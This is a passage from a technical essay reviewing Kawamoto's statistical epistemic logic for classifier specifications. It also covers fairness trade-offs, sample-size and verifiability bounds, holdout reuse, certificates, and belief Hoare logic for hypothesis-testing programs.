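Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, although missing a pedestrian is worse than raising a false alarm. A loss function assigns a loss to each pair of correct and predicted labels, and Kawamoto adds a formula λ_L(y, ŷ) that is true of a dataset when the average loss per row is at most L. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the detector's average loss is 50/1,000 = 0.05. If a missed pedestrian has a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the average is 0.24, compared with 0.8 for a detector that always raises an alarm and 4 for one that never does.

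The generalisation error is the expected loss on new data from the population. Kawamoto's formula for a generalisation error of at most L is

GE_L = (h(x, y) ∧ ψ(x, ŷ)) ⊃ λ_L(y, ŷ).

The condition before ⊃ keeps only the rows in which y is H's label for x and ŷ is C's. Kawamoto includes it because his model allows every combination of values as a row, even one in which ŷ is not C's label for x. If the records are correct, the condition removes no rows.

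The meaning of GE_L depends on the world at which one evaluates it. At w_true, the population, it is the claim developers care about. At w_test, it gives an estimate, and at w_train, the training data, it gives the training error. A classifier is overfitted if it does much better on its training data than on new data. To limit overfitting, developers can require GE_{L_train+ε} of the test dataset, where L_train is the training error and ε is a margin they choose. If the detector errs on 1% of its training photographs and the margin is 0.02, its test loss of 0.05 exceeds the limit of 0.03.

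λ_L is a new primitive in the language. P_I compares one proportion with fixed bounds, whereas an average loss adds up several proportions with different weights. The costs of 20 and 1 do not appear in the formula, so anyone reading the specification has to look them up elsewhere.

Developers often clean or alter data before a test. The operator Δ_T represents this by evaluating a formula on the dataset transformed by T. Suppose T discards blurred photographs, which contain 10 of the pedestrians, and the detector missed 8 of those. The cleaning raises recall from 0.95 to 188/190, or about 0.99, so Δ_T (ped ⊃ P_≥0.98 alarm) is true. Because the formula names T, a reader can check whether the same cleaning will take place on the road. In this case it will not, because a moving car cannot exclude pedestrians who appear blurred.

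### Comparing two groups

Fairness requirements compare a classifier's results for different groups of people. Kawamoto considers only the results, not the process that produced them. He cites earlier research showing that many seemingly neutral features are statistically related to sensitive attributes such as gender or age, so deleting these attributes from the data is often ineffective or even harmful.

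"The recall is the same in both groups" is awkward to write with P_I because the requirement does not fix the value. A recall of 0.7 would do, as long as both groups have it. In 2020 Kawamoto added an operator for such comparisons. The formula ψ₀ ~_{z,ε} ψ₁ is true at a dataset w when

D(σ_{w|ψ₀}(z) ‖ σ_{w|ψ₁}(z)) ≤ ε.

It holds if the distribution of column z among the rows that satisfy ψ₀ differs by at most ε from its distribution among the rows that satisfy ψ₁. For D, Kawamoto uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. If the column contains only "yes" and "no", this is the difference between the shares of "yes" in the two groups.

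Suppose a training programme wants a classifier to predict which applicants would finish its course. It tests the classifier on 2,000 past applicants, all of whom it admitted, so it knows who finished. Half of the 1,000 applicants in group A finished, but only a fifth of the 1,000 in group B did.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished (base rate) | 500 (0.50) | 200 (0.20) |
| Finished, and C predicted it | 450 | 180 |
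| Dropped out, but C predicted a finish | 50 | 80 |
| Share of positive predictions | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| True-positive rate (recall) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Kawamoto follows a common classification of fairness requirements into three families. Without the condition that the records are correct, his formulas are as follows, where A and B are true of the members of each group:

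| Family | Formula | What must be equal | Smallest ε that the classifier satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | A ~_{ŷ,ε} B | share of each prediction | 0.24 |
| Separation | for each actual label ℓ, (A ∧ h_ℓ) ~_{ŷ,ε} (B ∧ h_ℓ) | recall and specificity | 0 |
| Sufficiency | for each predicted label ℓ, (A ∧ ψ_ℓ) ~_{y,ε} (B ∧ ψ_ℓ) | precision and negative predictive value | 0.21 |

Independence, also called demographic parity, does not depend on who finished. Separation compares applicants with the same outcome, so the programme may admit fewer people from a group in which fewer would finish. Sufficiency compares applicants with the same prediction and requires that a prediction be equally reliable for both groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker form of separation that compares only the people with the advantageous label, here those who would finish.

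Independence does not guarantee that a pedestrian detector detects men and women equally well. Kawamoto uses this example and wrongly concludes that independence makes them equally detectable and "hence equally safe". Suppose the detector is run on 200 photographs, one each of 100 men and 100 women, and that 50 of the men and 25 of the women are crossing the road. If it finds 25 of the crossing men and all 25 crossing women, with no false alarms, it raises an alarm on a quarter of the photographs in each group. Independence holds, but the detector misses half of the crossing men and none of the crossing women, which separation would not allow.

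Kawamoto is more careful about separation. His formula compares detection rates among the pedestrians a human can recognise, so he claims only that men and women are hit "as fairly as by the human-driven car". If H overlooks more women than men, the women H missed do not count as pedestrians, and the formula can still be true.

### The detour through counterfactual knowledge

The 2019 version of the logic had no ~ operator. Kawamoto noted that he could state equal recall by quantifying over numbers: for every i between 0 and 1, the recall is i in group A if and only if it is i in group B. He chose to express the comparison in terms of knowledge instead.

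K_ε concerns the worlds that the observer cannot distinguish from her own, and Kawamoto defined a second operator, K̄_ε, for the worlds that she *can* distinguish from it. He called this counterfactual knowledge, meaning that the observer would know φ if she had seen something different. K̄_ε φ is true exactly when every world in which φ is false looks the same as the current one. If φ is "this is not the group B data", the formula means that the group B data look the same as the current data. If one first deletes everyone outside group A, the formula expresses independence.

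The difficulty was expressing "this is the group B data". Any dataset can be a world, so Kawamoto needed an extra formula, ξ_d, to restrict attention to worlds drawn from one dataset d. He needed another operator to ensure that such a world contained every group B row of d. In 2020 he replaced this construction with ~, explaining that the old version required an additional formula and was complicated and unintuitive. He says in a footnote that he also corrected errors, but doesn't list them.

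At least one error, in the 2019 paper's formula for individual fairness, is serious. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar predictions, so the formula should compare one person with another. Instead, both sides of the formula have the same condition, that the records of C's predictions are correct, and this condition selects the whole dataset. The formula therefore compares the dataset with itself and is true of every classifier. The 2020 paper leaves out individual fairness.

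The change of notation also removed most of the connection between fairness and knowledge. One can still read A ~_{ŷ,ε} B to mean that an observer who saw only the distribution of predictions could not tell the groups apart. But this ε is the amount of bias someone has chosen to tolerate, so collecting more data does not shrink it.

### Requirements that exclude each other

The programme's classifier satisfies separation exactly and fails independence and sufficiency by a wide margin. This follows from the base rates, however the developers trained the classifier.

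Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that explains why. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its precision, and FPR and FNR its false-positive and false-negative rates. In a group of N people, there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, by the definition of precision. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who are actually negative gives

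FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. To reach a precision of 0.90 in group B and still find 180 of its 200 finishers, the classifier could make only 20 false positives there instead of 80. Its false-positive rate in group B would be 0.025, a quarter of the rate in group A. Equal opportunity and equal precision would hold, but separation would fail.

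Chouldechova applied the equation to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both claims on ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County. The score had roughly equal precision for both groups at every cutoff from 4 upwards on its ten-point scale, but its error rates were unequal across the range of cutoffs. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal false-negative rates would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for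 white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false-negative rate for black defendants, which widens the gap.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general result about three conditions on scores between 0 and 1. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, a fraction s of the people with score s are positive. Balance for the positive class means that the positive members of both groups have the same average score, and balance for the negative class is the same condition for the negative members. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

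The proof starts from calibration, which makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of negative people and y that of positive people. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so (1 − p)x + py = p for each group. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the two equations simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every negative person scores 0 and every positive person scores 1.

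The theorem covers classifiers that only answer yes or no, because each answer can be scored by the share of people given that answer who are positive. Sufficiency then implies calibration, and separation implies the two balance conditions. The result does not depend on how the scores are computed, so it also applies to human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions hold within a small tolerance, then the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect, and both approximations tighten as the tolerance shrinks.

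For a yes-or-no classifier and two groups with different base rates, simple algebra shows which requirements can hold together:

| Requirements | Both can hold only if |
|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | every answer is right, or every answer is wrong |
| Separation and equal precision | every "yes" is right, or every "yes" is wrong |
| Independence and separation | "yes" is equally likely for positive and negative people |
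| Independence and sufficiency | (never) |

A classifier that makes no false-positive predictions and finds 70% of the positive people in each group has equal precision and equal error rates, whatever the base rates. Chouldechova overlooks this case in stating that these requirements always conflict when base rates differ. Sufficiency still fails for this classifier, because its negative predictions are less reliable in the group with more positive people. Similarly, a classifier that tosses a coin for each person is useless but satisfies independence and the two balance conditions, although Kleinberg and colleagues describe independence as inconsistent with those conditions.

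One can state the conflict between separation and sufficiency in StatEL itself. If there are two labels, and groups A and B make up the whole dataset, this formula is true at every world:

(separation ∧ sufficiency) → (A ~_{y,0} B ∨ P_1 (ψ ↔ h) ∨ P_0 (ψ ↔ h)).

Here separation and sufficiency are the formulas above with ε = 0. A ~_{y,0} B means that the base rates are equal, and the last two terms mean that the classifier is always right or always wrong. Kawamoto proves several relationships among his performance and robustness formulas but none among his fairness formulas, and this result would have been a good example. The logic doesn't help much with the proof, though, because the proof is arithmetic with fractions and the laws he gives for StatEL contain no such arithmetic.

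A developer with conflicting requirements has to give up at least one. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which, and neither does Chouldechova, who describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The consequences can guide the choice. Chouldechova considers a policy under which defendants with a high-risk rating get the maximum sentence and all others get the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the difference in false-positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two sentences. If the rates differ by 0.2 and the sentences by three years, the non-reoffenders in one group serve over seven months more on average. For that policy, separation seems the more important requirement.

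### What the notation adds

The formulas for performance and fairness don't contain K; Kawamoto uses it only for robustness, where he puts it in front of formulas like the one for recall. He acknowledges that most of the properties were already known and that the novelty is in expressing them logically. His definitions support this, because he usually writes a measure first as an ordinary conditional probability and then translates it into a formula. The sentence "the probability that C answers ℓ, given that H does, is at least 0.9" is just as precise as the corresponding formula.

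The notation has some practical advantages. It shows which rows a percentage refers to, and it makes confusing precision with recall a visible mistake, because the two sides of ⊃ are swapped. It specifies what happens when a group or a label is missing from the data. It also lets developers combine a condition, a transformation and a measure in one formula without naming each combination. These advantages are useful for writing specifications, but they don't show that this part of the subject needs a logic of knowledge.

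Kawamoto covers only supervised learning, in which every example has a correct label. He excludes the learning algorithm, the quality of the training data, the quality of the tests, explainability, behaviour over time, and the behaviour of the larger system. He therefore also leaves out the fairness requirement that developers not explicitly use sensitive attributes when they train the model. That requirement concerns the training process, and he doubts that StatEL is suited to it.

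Some of these exclusions matter a great deal for the pedestrian detector. If the dataset contains no one in a wheelchair, the recall formula can still be true, and the gap will show only if someone thinks to add a separate requirement for wheelchair users. Time also matters, because a car takes many photographs of the same person. A detector with a recall of 0.95 might miss each pedestrian in one photograph out of twenty, and usually detect them in the next. Or it might miss one pedestrian in twenty in every photograph, and the car could hit them. The recall formula is true in both cases because the model treats a dataset as an unordered collection of rows.

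## What a passed test shows about unseen data

The pedestrian detector found 55 of the 60 pedestrians on snowy roads in its test dataset, so "recall above 0.9 in snow" is true at w_test. The developers want it to be true at w_true, the population of all photographs that such cars will take. Kawamoto treats w_test as an approximation of w_true and does not say how good the approximation is. Statistical methods can estimate how good it is if the photographs are independent draws from the population and nobody adjusted the detector after seeing them.

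### The exact bound

If the detector's true recall in snow is p, the probability that it finds at least k of n pedestrians is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

The tester rejects every value of p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. For 55 out of 60, the probability equals 5% at p = 0.833, which is her one-sided 95% lower bound. The data are compatible with a detector that misses one snowy pedestrian in six. A detector with a recall of exactly 0.9, which would violate the requirement, finds at least 55 of 60 about 44% of the time.

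To support the claim at the 5% level, the detector would have to find at least 59 of the 60, because finding 58 gives a p-value of 0.053. If it kept finding 55 in every 60, the tester would need about 900 snowy pedestrians before her lower bound passed 0.9.

| Measured on | Correct | Observed | Exact lower bound | Hoeffding lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all photographs (accuracy) | 950 of 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.911 |
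| all pedestrians (recall) | 190 of 200 | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.863 |
| pedestrians in snow (recall) | 55 of 60 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.759 |
| one pedestrian at night (recall) | 1 of 1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0 |

In the last row, a single detected pedestrian satisfies the night requirement, so the formula is true at w_test but supports almost no claim about night driving.

The same calculation applies to things missing from the dataset. Kawamoto notes in a footnote that a finite test dataset can miss data that the true distribution produces with very small probability. If none of 1,000 photographs shows a wheelchair user, the 95% upper bound on the share of such photographs in the population is 0.3%. All of these figures assume that the photographs were sampled independently. If the 60 photographs of pedestrians in snow showed only six people, ten times each, they would provide much less information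 than 60 independent photographs.

### Planning the size of a test

The exact bound needs the result of the test. For planning, testers often use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rate p is. If p̂ is the rate in a sample of n,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To keep the right-hand side at or below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05 this gives 738 examples. Halving ε to 0.025 for more precision raises the number to 2,952, whereas cutting δ to 0.005 for more confidence raises it only to 1,199.

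Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rates near 0 or 1, as the last column of the table shows (that column uses the one-sided version, without the factor of 2). But the inequality also applies to average losses. If the loss per photograph lies between 0 and B, the required sample grows by a factor of B². With a loss of 20 for a missed pedestrian, estimating the average loss to within 0.05 takes about 295,000 photographs. Methods that account for how rarely the large losses occur can need fewer.

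The n in these formulas is the number of rows that remain after conditioning. Only 60 of the 1,000 test photographs show a pedestrian in snow. At that rate, a tester needs 12,300 photographs to get 738 that do. She can save effort by photographing only pedestrians in snow, which amounts to sampling directly from w_true restricted to the rows that the requirement is about. This works for recall but not for precision, which depends on how common pedestrians are and so needs photographs in their natural proportions.

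### Several requirements at once

Kawamoto's requirement for several situations is a conjunction of recall formulas, one for each situation. A tester who asserts only the whole conjunction doesn't need a stricter significance level for each part. Suppose she asserts it only when every part passes its own test at the 5% level. If the conjunction is false of the population, at least one part is false, and that part passes at most 5% of the time. Her risk of a false assertion is therefore at most 5%, however many parts there are.

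However, good detectors fail more often when they must pass every test. A detector with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing all ten.

She does need a correction if she reports separately which requirements hold. If 20 requirements are all false and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of requirements. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, the number of examples needed grows slowly. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,337 examples in each subset for 20 requirements, instead of 738, and 2,120 for 1,000 requirements. The same correction applies if a developer tests 20 finished versions of the detector and reports the best.

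### Using the same test dataset again

The correction works only if the tester could have listed all the claims before she saw any results. In practice, developers test a detector, change it in response to the score, and test it again on the same photographs. The changed detector depends on the test dataset, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

Using test results to build a classifier can raise its test score without improving its accuracy on new data. Suppose a developer writes 501 classifiers that guess at random and checks whether each one scores above 50% on a test dataset of 1,000 photographs. She reverses the answers of those that don't, then combines all 501 by majority vote. The adjusted classifiers are each right on about 51.3% of the test photographs, and the majority vote is right on about 71% of them but only half of new photographs.

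*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to bound how much reusing a test dataset can mislead a developer. If k bits are enough to describe all the answers she has received so far, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, and so at most 2ᵏ classifiers she might submit next. The probability that the test misleads her about the next one is at most 2ᵏ times the probability for a classifier fixed in advance. For ε = δ = 0.05, the guarantee still holds for the next classifier after one pass-or-fail answer from a dataset of 1,000 photographs, or after 66 from a dataset of 10,000. If the developer sees the exact number of correct predictions each time, the larger dataset can give only five answers. These are worst-case limits, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the test dataset will probably do less harm than they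 allow for.

A test dataset therefore stays useful for longer if less information about it is revealed. Dwork and colleagues applied this principle in an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the developer's access to the test data. She may use the training data freely. When she asks for a classifier's score, Thresholdout compares its scores on the training and test data. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training score, so she learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the test score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it returns no more scores.

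The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test dataset, as long as few of the classifiers overfit. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for 100 questions, fewer than ten of which involve overfitting, with ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 55 million test examples. Collecting a fresh sample of 1,659 examples for every question would give the same guarantee with about 166,000 in total. At these settings, the theorem requires less data than fresh samples only after some 32,000 questions. The algorithm may well work with far less data than the proof requires, but a tester who wants a guarantee should keep a sealed test dataset and use it only once.

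### Which requirements data can confirm

More data cannot settle every requirement. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) identifies exactly which hypotheses random samples can confirm. It defines confirmation in terms of the chance of error, because a random sample is often logically compatible with every hypothesis. For example, even a detector with a recall of 0.01 could find 55 of 60 pedestrians.

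A hypothesis H is verifiable if, for every α above 0, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions:

1. If H is false, the test concludes H with probability at most α, at every sample size.
2. If H is true, the probability that the test concludes H approaches 1 as the sample grows.

A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable. For example, someone watching an unknown program run can verify that it halts, so they can refute the hypothesis that it runs forever, but they cannot verify that hypothesis.

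Under mild conditions, Genin and Kelly prove that H is verifiable exactly when it is an open set in the weak topology, a standard way of defining which probability distributions are close. For a single rate such as recall, a set is open if, for every value in it, all rates close enough to that value are also in the set. "Recall above 0.9" is open. If the true recall is 0.92, every value less than 0.02 away also satisfies the requirement, and a large enough sample will rule out the rest.

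A test on a finite sample cannot reliably confirm that recall is exactly 0.9, because the claim is false even if recall differs from 0.9 by a tiny amount. Suppose a test on 1,000 pedestrians concludes "exactly 0.9" in 80% of experiments when that is true. If the recall is 0.9001 instead, the samples look almost the same, and the test still concludes "exactly 0.9" in over 79% of experiments. A larger sample could distinguish 0.9001 from 0.9, but there would still be values too close to 0.9 for it to distinguish reliably.

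| Requirement on the population | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|
| recall above 0.9 | yes | no |
| recall at least 0.9 | no | yes |
| recall exactly 0.9 | no | yes |
| recall strictly between 0.88 and 0.92 | yes | no |
| recall in two groups differs by less than 0.05 | yes | no |
| recall in two groups is identical (ε = 0) | no | yes |

(The table assumes that every group in a requirement makes up a positive share of the population.) Data can therefore refute exact fairness but never establish it. In a weaker sense, a tester can still learn whether a classifier is exactly fair. If she presumes that it is until the data show otherwise, she can make sure that she eventually settles on the right answer, whether or not the classifier is fair. But she cannot bound the chance that her current answer is wrong, and a developer who must certify a classifier by a given date needs such a bound.

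The theorem also supports Kawamoto's choice to make a conditional requirement false when no row satisfies its condition. This choice keeps "recall above 0.9 in snow" verifiable. If the requirement were true of a population without snowy photographs, we could never confirm it for that population, because one with a tiny share of snowy photographs, on which the model's recall was 0, would look almost the same.

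Genin and Kelly also prove that a finite conjunction of verifiable requirements is verifiable, by the argument given above for joining situations with "and". Their proof that open sets are verifiable contains another useful construction, for a tester who looks at the result after every new example. She concludes that a rate exceeds b only when the observed rate after n examples exceeds b + tₙ, where

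tₙ = √( ln(π²n² / 6α) / (2n) ).

The chances of a false conclusion then add up to at most α over all sample sizes, so she may stop whenever she likes. But if she observes a recall of 0.95, she needs about 4,000 pedestrians to conclude that the true recall is above 0.9, compared with 600 if she applies Hoeffding's inequality once.

### Choosing intervals and tolerances

In practice, these results mean that a requirement should leave room around the performance that the developers expect. In a formula P_I, the interval I should have a strict bound on any side that the tester must confirm, and a fairness requirement should have an ε above 0. The difference between "above 0.9" and "at least 0.9" matters only if the true recall is exactly 0.9. Verifiability guarantees only that some sample size is large enough, and the distance between the bound and the true performance determines how large it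 must be. To confirm a recall above 0.9 at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, a tester needs about 200 pedestrians if the true recall is 0.95, about 5,500 if it is 0.91, and over half a million if it is 0.901.

The interval checked on the test dataset should be narrower than the one required of the population. With 200 pedestrians, a test result supports the conclusion "recall above 0.9" at the 5% level only if the model misses at most 12, which is a test recall of at least 0.94. So if the requirement at w_true is ped ⊃ P_>0.9 alarm, the formula to evaluate at w_test is ped ⊃ P_≥0.94 alarm. With 60 pedestrians, the model can miss only one, so the threshold at w_test rises to 59/60, or about 0.983. Kawamoto uses the same formula at both worlds, which gives an estimate but no margin for sampling error.

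Tolerances need the same margin. The training programme's classifier had a recall of exactly 0.90 in both groups, but the test dataset contained 500 finishers from group A and 200 from group B. By the usual normal approximation, the data support only the claim that the recalls in the population differ by less than about 0.04. Lowering that bound to 0.01 would require about 4,900 finishers in each group, even if the observed recalls were again identical.

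As with the coin, a failed test may only mean that the sample was too small. If the model detects 55 of 60 pedestrians in snow, the 95% upper bound on its recall in snow is 0.967.

### One trained model or the method that produced it

A company that retrains its detector every month would like to test its training procedure once and then rely on every detector the procedure produces. Luo and Barber (2024) show in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* how much harder this is than testing one detector. They note that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable. For example, a paper may claim that logistic regression works well on a problem when its evidence concerns a single model fitted to a single dataset.

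The risk of a trained model is its generalisation error, which is easy to estimate from data held back from training. The risk of a training algorithm A, for training sets of size n, is the average risk of the models it produces across all training sets of that size that might be drawn. Luo and Barber consider black-box tests of an algorithm's risk, which may run the algorithm as often as they like, on real or invented data, but cannot inspect how it works. They require a test to be valid for every algorithm and population, meaning that the probability of wrongly declaring the risk to be below a threshold τ is at most α.

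The difficulty comes from algorithms that fail on rare training sets. Suppose algorithm A always produces a perfect classifier. Algorithm A′ does the same unless its training data include one peculiar photograph, in which case it produces a classifier that is always wrong. Let the photograph be just common enough to appear in a fraction τ of training sets of size n, so that A′ has a risk of τ. If the tester has N examples in total, the photograph is absent from all of them with probability (1 − τ)^(N/n). In that case she cannot distinguish A′ from A, and inventing data won't help unless she happens to invent that photograph. A valid test may pass A′ with probability at most α, so the probability that it passes the perfect algorithm A is at most about

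α / (1 − τ)^(N/n).

Their theorem gives this limit as a special case. With N = n + 1 and τ = 0.5, the test only checks whether an algorithm does better than guessing, yet even a perfect algorithm passes with probability at most about 2α. With an error threshold of 5% and α = 0.05, the tester needs about 54 times as many examples as a training set contains to have an 80% chance of passing a perfect algorithm. For a detector trained on 100,000 photographs, that is 5.4 million photographs.

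Cross-validation trains a model repeatedly on most of the data and tests it each time on the rest, but reusing the examples this way does not get round the limit. In ten-fold cross-validation, N is only 1.1 times n, and the chance of passing a perfect algorithm is at most 5.3%, compared with 5% for a test that ignores the data and passes algorithms at random. Cross-validation can still give good estimates for the algorithms that people actually use, but it cannot guarantee them without assumptions. No assumption-free test does much better than a simple one that splits the data into batches of n + 1, trains on n examples in each batch, tests on the remaining one, and counts the errors.

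Luo and Barber prove that the same limit holds even if the algorithm is assumed to be stable, meaning that leaving out one training example hardly changes the loss. The exception is when the algorithm is so stable that different training sets give models with nearly the same risk, but then testing one model is enough anyway.

StatEL formulas fall under the easier of these two cases because they describe a classifier that has already been trained. A passed test supports a claim only about the detector tested, so if the company retrains it, the new detector needs its own test.

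### When the population changes

All the bounds so far apply to the population the test data came from. If the company sells its cars in another country or fits a different camera, the relevant world becomes w_new. More photographs from w_true narrow the interval around the recall in w_true, but the recall in w_new may lie far outside that interval.

Sometimes only the mixture of situations changes. In the test dataset, 30% of pedestrians appeared in snow. If the figure in the new country is 90%, and the detector performs as before within each type of weather, its overall recall will be 0.9 × 0.917 + 0.1 × 0.964 = 0.921. A detector that meets a separate requirement for each situation will then still meet them all, but it may no longer meet a single requirement on overall recall, which is a good reason to write separate requirements. But the old data cannot show that performance within each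 situation stays the same, so that assumption needs separate evidence.

If the total variation distance between the old and new populations is at most 0.05, accuracy falls by at most 0.05, by the definition of total variation. This bound gives much weaker protection to conditional requirements, such as recall in snow. Photographs of pedestrians in snow make up 6% of all photographs, and the detector finds the pedestrians in 5.5% of all photographs. If the new population replaces 5% of all photographs, all showing pedestrians in snow that the detector finds, with ones showing pedestrians in snow that it misses, recall in snow falls from 0.917 to 0.083. The tester also cannot estimate the size of the change from old data alone.

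The reliable remedy is to label a sample from w_new and test again. When the user of a model has much less data than its developer, a certificate can reduce the amount she needs for the test. This idea grew out of research on untrusted learners. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff began the study of protocols in which a verifier queries a more powerful learner and decides whether to accept its result. In one of their protocols, the verifier asks the learner to label examples and hides among them some whose labels she already knows, so that she can detect false answers.

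*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows how a user can check a model without interacting with the learner. It considers training algorithms that make a series of k queries about population averages, such as the direction in which a small change to the model would reduce its expected loss. Because each query depends on earlier answers, the learner faces the problem of reusing data and needs a sample whose size grows roughly with √k. The learner then publishes the model together with all the answers, and a user checks them against a sample from her own population. Her queries were fixed before she drew that sample, so the ordinary correction for multiple tests applies, and her sample size need grow only with log k.

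If the user accepts the certificate, then with high probability the model is as valid for her population as one that the same algorithm would have produced from her own data. This holds even if the learner used a different population or cheated. The guarantee is relative to the algorithm, so if the algorithm tends to produce detectors that miss people in snow, a certified detector may miss them too. Checking takes about as much computation as running the algorithm, so the user saves data but not computing time. If her population differs from the learner's, even an honest learner's certificate may fail the check, which leaves her without a model.

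### Generalisation bounds checked by machine

One can also try to prove, without holding data back, that performance on the training data carries over to the population. The simplest such generalisation bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to every classifier that training could have produced. If there are M of them, ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²) training examples suffice. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, M is 2 to the power of 32 million, and with ε = δ = 0.05 the bound requires about 4.4 billion photographs. Sharper bounds exist, and researchers have begun to check their proofs with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a mathematical argument. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) credits Bagnall and Stewart with a system in the proof assistant Coq that proves generalisation bounds for trained models. Sonoda (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization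 Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, uses another assistant, Lean 4, to check a bound based on how flexible a class of models is. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, had AI agents write detailed Lean proofs following strategies designed by humans, and found unstated assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks. Elmecker-Plakolm (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, applies verification to the training process. He treats stability as a specification, computes bounds on it by analysing the algorithm's internals, which Luo and Barber's black-box tests are not allowed to do, and reports results for classifiers trained on top of large language models. A machine-checked proof removes doubt about the mathematics, but someone must still judge whether the training data were independent draws from the right population and whether the resulting bound is small enough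 to be useful. Some certificates do not cover generalisation itself. The one in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proves that a developer correctly computed a number that tends to accompany good generalisation, but the link between the two remains empirical.

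## Verifying the program that runs the statistical test

The bounds on a detector's recall assume that the analyst ran a suitable test and reported every test she ran. She may have used a test whose assumptions her data violate, or tried ten tests and reported only the best. StatEL can express what a test result rules out, but it cannot describe the steps of an analysis. Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022), in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*, developed a logic to expose such mistakes in the program that performs the analysis. The logic extends a preliminary version they presented in *Formalizing Statistical Beliefs in Hypothesis Testing Using Program Logic* (2021).

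### A specification for a test program

Ordinary Hoare logic, introduced in 1969, specifies a program C with a triple, {ψ} C {φ}. The triple is valid if, whenever C starts with the precondition ψ true and finishes, the postcondition φ is true afterwards. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is valid because adding 1 to a non-negative number gives at least 1. Belief Hoare logic adds a command, α := f_A(y), which runs the hypothesis test A on the dataset y and stores the p-value in α.

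The main example compares three drugs that may lower blood pressure. Drug 1 combines drugs 2 and 3, and the analyst wants to know whether it works better than both. Her program first tests whether drugs 1 and 2 differ in their average effect. If the p-value is below 0.05, it goes on to test drug 1 against drug 3, and otherwise it stops:

α₁₂ := test(1, 2); if α₁₂ < 0.05 then α₁₃ := test(1, 3) else skip.

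The precondition has three parts:

- The values for each drug are independent draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known variance.
- The analyst considers it possible that drug 1 differs from both of the others.
- Nobody has run a hypothesis test yet.

The hypothesis must be possible because a test cannot support a claim that the analyst already knows to be false. Suppose an engineer runs one detector on two samples of photographs, and a test for a difference between "the two detectors" gives a p-value of 0.01. She knows there is only one detector, so the result can only mean that the samples differed by chance or came from different populations.

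Which version of a test an analyst may use also depends on what she considers possible. The drug program uses two-tailed Z-tests, which divide the difference between two averages by its standard error and count large values in either direction as evidence. An upper-tailed test counts only large positive values. If the statistic is 1.8, the two-tailed p-value is 0.072 and the upper-tailed one is 0.036, so an analyst who chooses the direction after seeing the data can make a non-significant result significant at the 0.05 level. Belief Hoare logic permits the upper-tailed test only if she knew beforehand that the difference could not be negative.

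The drug example is a little imprecise about the direction of the effect. The analyst asks whether drug 1 is better than both others, but her two-tailed tests can show only that it is different from them, so a drug that was worse than both would satisfy the same postcondition.

### What the analyst believes after the test

The postcondition describes a statistical belief, which Kawamoto and colleagues define as knowledge of a disjunction. With readable names in place of their symbols, the belief in φ from test A on dataset y, at a p-value of at most ε, is

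K^{≤ε}_{y,A} φ = K(φ ∨ unlucky ∨ ¬requirements).

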